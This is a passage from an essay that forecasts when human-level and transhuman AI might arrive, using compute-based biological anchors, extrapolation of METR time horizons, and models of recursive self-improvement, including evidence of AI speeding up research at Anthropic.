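In 1998 Bostrom repeated the calculation with two estimates of the brain's speed. The lower one, 10¹⁴ operations per second, was Moravec's updated estimate based on the retina. For the upper one, Bostrom multiplied his estimate of five hundred trillion synapses by 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. The speed of the fastest supercomputer at the time had to double about 6 times to reach the lower figure and 16 times to reach the upper. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024.

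Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the upper one in 2018. Other hardware forecasts did worse. As Yudkowsky recalls, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. The best consumer graphics card that year cost $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second.

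Bostrom knew that hardware alone wouldn't be enough. He guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles by about 2012, and allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to the fastest machines. His case for superhuman AI in the first third of the century relied on these estimates. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present the case for that date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Neuroscientists did not reach that understanding by 2012, and researchers still don't know all the rules by which the brain learns.

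But Bostrom was right that a lack of computing power had held AI back. For decades, AI researchers had used machines that ran about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out that many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on much faster machines.

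### From running a brain to training one

A brain-sized network must be trained before it is useful, and training takes far more computation than running. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to human-level AI.

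Cotra used biology to make six estimates, called "biological anchors", of the computation needed for training, and gave each a weight. The estimates are in FLOP, the total number of operations in the training run, and assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical size (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
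| Genome | Brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, examples of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All six are much too low | – | 10% |

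A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra set the lifetime anchor ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. A figure near 10²⁴ would also have implied that the largest AI systems of the time were already close to transformative.

The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight. They calculate the training cost as

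operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

The length of an example is roughly how much experience the network needs before it's clear whether a change to its connections has helped. For a network that predicts the next word, this is clear immediately, but for one that learns to run research projects, it might take months. Cotra considered the length of an example the model's biggest uncertainty. Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that many long tasks can be broken into short ones. For example, a network that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay one sentence at a time.

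Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was about 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives about 51% by 2056 and 63% by 2076.

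Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chances to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. This was partly because Cotra now thought that AI would only need to automate most AI research, since it could then quickly develop the remaining abilities, and that short examples might be enough to train such a system.

A reader of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noticed that, under these figures, the chance of human-level AI rises by 3.75 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training could not keep growing so fast, and that progress would probably slow once spending levelled off. If Cotra is right, the chance will not keep rising at the same rate until 2076.

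### Growth since 2020

Computing has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. The measured figures for price and spending below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Input | Cotra's assumption from 2025, per year | Measured, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× to 1.4× | about 3× |
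| All three together | about 2.5× | about 15× |

The figure for algorithms measures how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between roughly three- and fourfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a far higher rate for matching what earlier systems could do, but its estimate leaves out many proprietary models and is sensitive to a single system, Grok 3.

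Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that Cotra's main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow test more easily than general ability. But image recognition was a fairly easy task with few big gains left, and algorithms for the most advanced AI have improved faster.

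For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra also assumed that algorithms could become at most about 1,000 times more efficient by 2100. If their efficiency tripled every year, they passed that limit in 2026. Either the limit was far too low or much of the measured progress doesn't bring human-level AI closer.

Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with predicting the growth in spending fairly well. This is true of the years before 2025, but the slowdown Cotra expected after that hasn't happened.

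Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model allowed for AI speeding up its own development, and predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. In 2025 John Crox reran it for *Takeoff speeds update*, replacing growth of 2.5× a year with 12×. This alone moved the date to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and the two changes together gave late 2028. The 2034 date has better support, because Crox based the 12× on measurements and admits that the 2.5% is hard to verify.

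### Redoing the calculation

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, they were 243 times as efficient by 2025, and the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Researchers call this adjusted figure "effective compute", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

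The medium-horizon anchor is 300,000 times as large. At 12× a year, the wait is log(300,000)/log(12), or about five years from mid-2025. Other anchors and growth rates give these dates:

| Anchor | 12× a year | 12× until mid-2030, then 2.5× | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, 10³² | 2028 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ | 2030 | 2030 | 2039 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁷ | 2032 | 2037 | 2045 |

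The middle column is the most realistic. If a training run cost $500 million in 2025 and the cost grew 3.5× a year, a run in 2030 would cost over $260 billion, close to 1% of American GDP. The supply of chips is another limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, while the largest training runs are growing 5×, so the share of new chips that one run needs doubles every year. If spending stopped growing in 2030 while chips improved 1.4× a year and algorithms 1.8×, total growth would still be 2.5× a year.

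The evolution anchor is 10,000 times larger than the long-horizon one. At a growth rate of 2.5× a year, reaching it would take ten more years, if chips and algorithms can still improve that much.

The dates show when enough computing power would be available if the anchors are right. The lowest, the lifetime anchor, has already failed, since by this calculation effective compute passed it in about 2024 and nobody has built human-level AI. If effective compute passes the long-horizon anchor in the 2030s or 2040s and there is still no human-level AI, most of Cotra's model will have failed too.

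Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* lets readers vary the investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and computation needed in a similar forecast.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argues that forecasts of this kind have never worked and never will. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a machine needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can easily graph only the first, and they can't derive the other two from biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. According to Yudkowsky, brains and AI systems differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy.

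Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods instead of steadily reducing the computation the old ones need. He did not believe that the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016. They should have been able to if better algorithms had only halved the computation needed every two to three years.

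The researcher Carl Shulman replied that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. Computing power also seems to explain more of the progress, so forecasters who work from inputs should give it the most attention.

Chess partly supports both of them. Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer world championship, with a modern one. Modern software could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computing, and modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But faster hardware alone could not have brought the old software to the level of 2015, because extra speed eventually stopped helping it. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that new algorithms matter mainly because they can use more computing than old ones. A steady trend in effective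 compute therefore depends on researchers continuing to find such algorithms.

They have done so since 2020. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has kept improving with scale, without the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. But Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date of 2050 was too late, and Cotra's revision and the measured growth both suggest he was right. In a later discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said that admitting ignorance is better than relying on a model with false premises.

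Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against precise dates. Moravec and Bostrom predicted the hardware well, but they couldn't work out from that when anyone would know how to use it. Cotra's model has the same weakness, and its many adjustable guesses make it easy to fit to whatever date its user already expects. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision moved the forecast earlier through several other changes rather than simply by raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

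The objection is weaker against a deadline thirty or fifty years away, because all the horizon anchors in the table fall before 2056 even at the slowest growth rate. If the failed lifetime anchor is left out, the anchors up to long horizon hold about 80% of the remaining weight. Someone who gives the model an even chance of being roughly right, and otherwise keeps the starting probability of 10%, would put the probability of human-level AI by 2056 at about 45%.

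## Extrapolating the measured progress of AI systems

Forecasts based on computing power assume that more computation will lead to more ability. Another way to forecast is to test what AI systems can do, record how quickly the results improve, and extend the trend. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, but it does need a measure of ability that remains meaningful when systems are far better than the ones it was designed for.

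### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics and, in November 2026, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. It has also become much better at unfamiliar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

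In software, the best systems often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

The same systems do worse when a program can't check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model had been "clearly below" it a year earlier. Faisal adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

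Ordinary office work is also still difficult for AI systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. None of these systems therefore counts as human-level AI yet.

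### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure for extrapolation. It is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

They begin by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task six times. Finally, the testers fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. It can be written as

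p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose H is 16 hours and b is 1. The system then has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, a 50% chance at 16 hours and a 20% chance at 64 hours, so its 80% time horizon is four hours. If the curve still held for very short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

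The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take people. It is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone, but AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate can include tasks that an AI always solves and tasks that it never solves. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

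The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who already knows the code would usually be faster. Each task must be a single piece of work that can't easily be split up, so a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

### Extending the trend

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated 4 and 4.5 months.

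The wait follows from the same kind of calculation as for computing power:

doubling time × log₂(target length / present length).

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would reach a working month in about 26 months, in mid-2028. If each takes seven months, it would take 40 months, until September 2029.

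METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the horizon was about a working week and the doubling time about 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, METR's usual headline rate, models would complete month-long tasks half the time by mid-2027, after just over two more doublings, or about seven months. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a month in early 2028.

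A month may be too low a target, but raising it changes the date less than one might expect:

| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 3.1 hours | 3.6 months each | 4.5 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |
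| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.7 | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 |

Extending the forecast from tasks that take a month to tasks that take a career, which is 480 times as long, adds only about five years even on the slowest trend. The forecast dates are therefore all close together, if growth continues at a steady rate and the tests measure the right thing.

### The Epoch index and the AI 2027 scenario

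Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. A model scores higher by doing well on benchmarks where most other models do poorly, so the index can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. It covers more than software and can add new benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR used Anthropic's internal version of the index when it found that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed.

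The index is better for comparing models than for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because no score on it corresponds to human-level ability. Adding 14 points a year until the end of 2056 would give a score of nearly 600, but nobody knows what that score would mean. The two models at the top of the index in November were among the six that failed Hong's employee test.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's forecasts for 2025 with what happened and found that the things they could measure were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace.

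At 0.65 times the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32 months, which moves the start of the change to late 2027. Its end moves from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow down, so they preferred to place the change between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The individual results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix problems in real software, they predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published, which contained an error.

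The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, though they trust that figure less. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the main estimate to about 75%, and in August they put it between 70% and 90%. A forecast that is too fast by a third, which is a serious error for someone planning for 2027, makes little difference to a deadline in 2056.

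### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A test measures a model's ability well only if its hardest tasks are still difficult for the model. METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model solves nearly all the tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is longer than most of the tasks tested, so a few results can change the estimate a lot.

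Estimates of an AI system's time horizon can be very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November tests include longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect AI systems' measured time horizons more than they affect the forecast date for reaching a given horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and differences between people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings,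 which would shift the forecast date by about five months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time itself.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easy range between about 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But the easy range can't explain the whole acceleration, because fast growth has continued well beyond 30 minutes, where Fithian found that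 difficulty rises fairly steadily.

### Why real work gives shorter horizons

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can score, but most jobs involve other people, missing information and no agreed way to measure success. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

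*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the difference between AI time horizons on real work and those inferred from benchmarks, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the same models' scores on the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

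Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177, but these are less convincing because they compare the companies' data with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. METR's figure for May was 3.1 hours, and even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached only six or seven hours by September. The gap may also look too large if some of the tasks staff gave to AI were impossible for anyone.

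Closing a 40-fold gap takes 5.3 doublings, which is 19 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and about three years if each takes seven. The gap therefore causes only a short delay if horizons for real work grow as fast as those for test tasks. Naam argues that they don't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a slower trend, but if the slower growth continues for another year or two, the dates in the table above will be far too early.

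METR compared different fields and found roughly exponential growth in time horizons outside software too, which gives some reason to expect similar growth in other fields. The horizons differed between fields, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### No agreed target

Even if we could measure the horizon perfectly, we would not know how long it must be for human-level AI. Forecasters disagree even about the horizon needed for a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines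 Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

It is easy to see why. A person who has spent three years on a project has also learned whom to trust, what the customer really wants and which earlier decisions were mistakes. A model could complete any well-specified three-year task and still be bad at deciding what to work on. Lifland and colleagues have therefore started using two other measures, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but the forecasters still disagreed about how long it might take if progress proved difficult:

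| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians are within about two years of each other, but the dates in the last column span forty years. Lifland had seen the same evidence as Kokotajlo, yet left a 10% chance that AI will not even automate coding until after October 2070. All three forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

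### Trends that bend

Forecasts that extend these trends have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached just over two. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative, and the horizon of a working week reported in November is right at the top of her range.

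*METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post on the January data, gives a fairly specific reason to expect a slowdown. It estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes part of the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Developers could quickly increase their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it becomes a large part, spending on it can grow only as fast as the total budget, so the post expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's figure of 3.6 months per doubling was equivalent to almost exactly tenfold growth a year.

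Growth could also speed up as AI does more of the research that improves AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

Past data can't show whether growth in the horizons will speed up or slow down. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date. But growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and until it begins to slow, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will stop.

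### What a few years of data can tell us about 2056

METR's record covers about seven years, and 2056 is thirty years away. No one should expect the trend to continue unchanged for that long. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2056, it would reach about 10¹⁷ hours, more than the total worked by everyone who has ever lived. It is more useful to ask how much growth could slow before the forecast failed.

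The lower of Naam's figures for real work is a horizon of nine minutes. To grow from there to three working years, a demanding target, the horizon must increase 40,000-fold, which is about 15 doublings. Reaching that target by 2056 requires a doubling every 23 months on average, less than a third of the speed of METR's long-run trend. Reaching it by 2076 requires a doubling every 39 months.

A slowdown in computing would probably slow the horizon's growth as well. In the calculation from biological anchors, growth in effective compute slows from 12× a year to 2.5× in mid-2030. If the horizon grows with effective compute, doublings would then take 2.7 times as long. The horizon for real work would reach three years in about 2036 if the doubling time before the slowdown is 4.5 months, or in about 2044 if it is seven months.

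Some occupations are probably much harder for AI than the work of OpenAI's and Google's staff. If the horizon in the hardest occupations is a hundred times shorter, at about five seconds, the two dates become 2043 and 2055. The date comes close to the strict deadline only when the slower trend, the slowdown in 2030 and this very low starting point are combined.

The forecast would therefore probably hold if growth slowed, but it could fail if growth stopped. AI could also become extremely good at long, well-defined tasks without acquiring some other ability that professional work needs. Seven years of data, mostly about software, can't rule out either possibility.

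Measured progress should still raise the 45% chance of human-level AI by 2056 estimated from computing power. Much of this progress reflects the same growth in computing, so only part of it is new evidence. The new part is that developers have used the extra computation to build systems that can complete much longer tasks and solve unfamiliar puzzles. If such progress is about twice as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2056 as in one where it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 62%.

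## Judging the step from human-level to transhuman AI

The 62% estimate is for human-level AI. The chance of transhuman AI also depends on how soon it follows human-level AI. Many forecasters expect a wait of only a year or two, because a machine that can do nearly all mental work can also do AI research.

### From I. J. Good to recursive self-improvement

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people could, that machine could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

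"Unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion need not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research has to wait for something else, such as computing power or data. For example, a machine might take one year to design its successor, and the successor might take two years to design the next.

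The current form of the argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software improvements. A better AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

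The process could start before AI reaches human level in every profession. AI research is mostly digital and many of its results are easy to measure, so it may be one of the first professions AI can take over. Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

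Whether the process accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work the software can do on a given set of chips.

When AI does the research, doubling the efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. But the next doubling takes more work, by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

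2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long.

Suppose that the first doubling takes six months, which is slightly faster than the recent pace, and that the number of chips never changes:

| Doubling of efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.7 |
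|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| Third | 4.8 months | 10.9 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 14.6 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 19.7 months |
| Tenth | 2.1 months | 7.2 years |
| All ten together | 3.1 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and twenty about a million times. Twenty doublings take about four years if r is 1.2 and about 550 years if r is 0.7. With r at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under five years, so it must stop being realistic before then.

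*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain might mean. A company could go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and 30 times as fast, to 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. Each of the 30 million would surpass a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert surpasses an average one. These machines would clearly be transhuman, although the paper gives the specific numbers little weight.

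### Published estimates of r

The main published estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, whose central values, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these levels, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. In the simple model above, that speedup takes about 19 months if r is 1.9 but over four years if r is 1.2, so their estimate requires a high r or a faster start. They also stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

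Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index improves AI research. They estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive, which would double productivity every five points. Based on reports from AI engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point, or a doubling every eight points, though the gain has been rising.

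The two results are compatible because Ho and Whitfill's r applies once AI does all the research, while the 9% describes a period when people still did much of it. The process could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough after full automation.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing, AI use, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, which they didn't test themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free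 use of Anthropic's models.

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about two, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

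METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause, and the staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

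Another plausible explanation for the speed-up is that Anthropic benefited from training its models to reason at length, as OpenAI had a year earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noted that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced such models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that increase.

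If reasoning training caused a single jump, Anthropic's progress should stay at about twice its old pace, but if AI is the main cause and keeps improving, the pace should keep rising. Another year of data should help show which explanation is right.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates how much more by starting from the two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training computation. Since training computation isn't growing any faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, raising output two- to threefold through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Researchers also use up the easy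 ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This is close to Cotra's estimate but is very loose evidence, because they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. An engineer who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait weeks for the result.

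METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described early signs that it soon might. The simple model of r assumes that AI does all the research, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic yet.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

METR's report was the main reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward on 10 November. They predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work, so it would cross the human-level and transhuman thresholds together.

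They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
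| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

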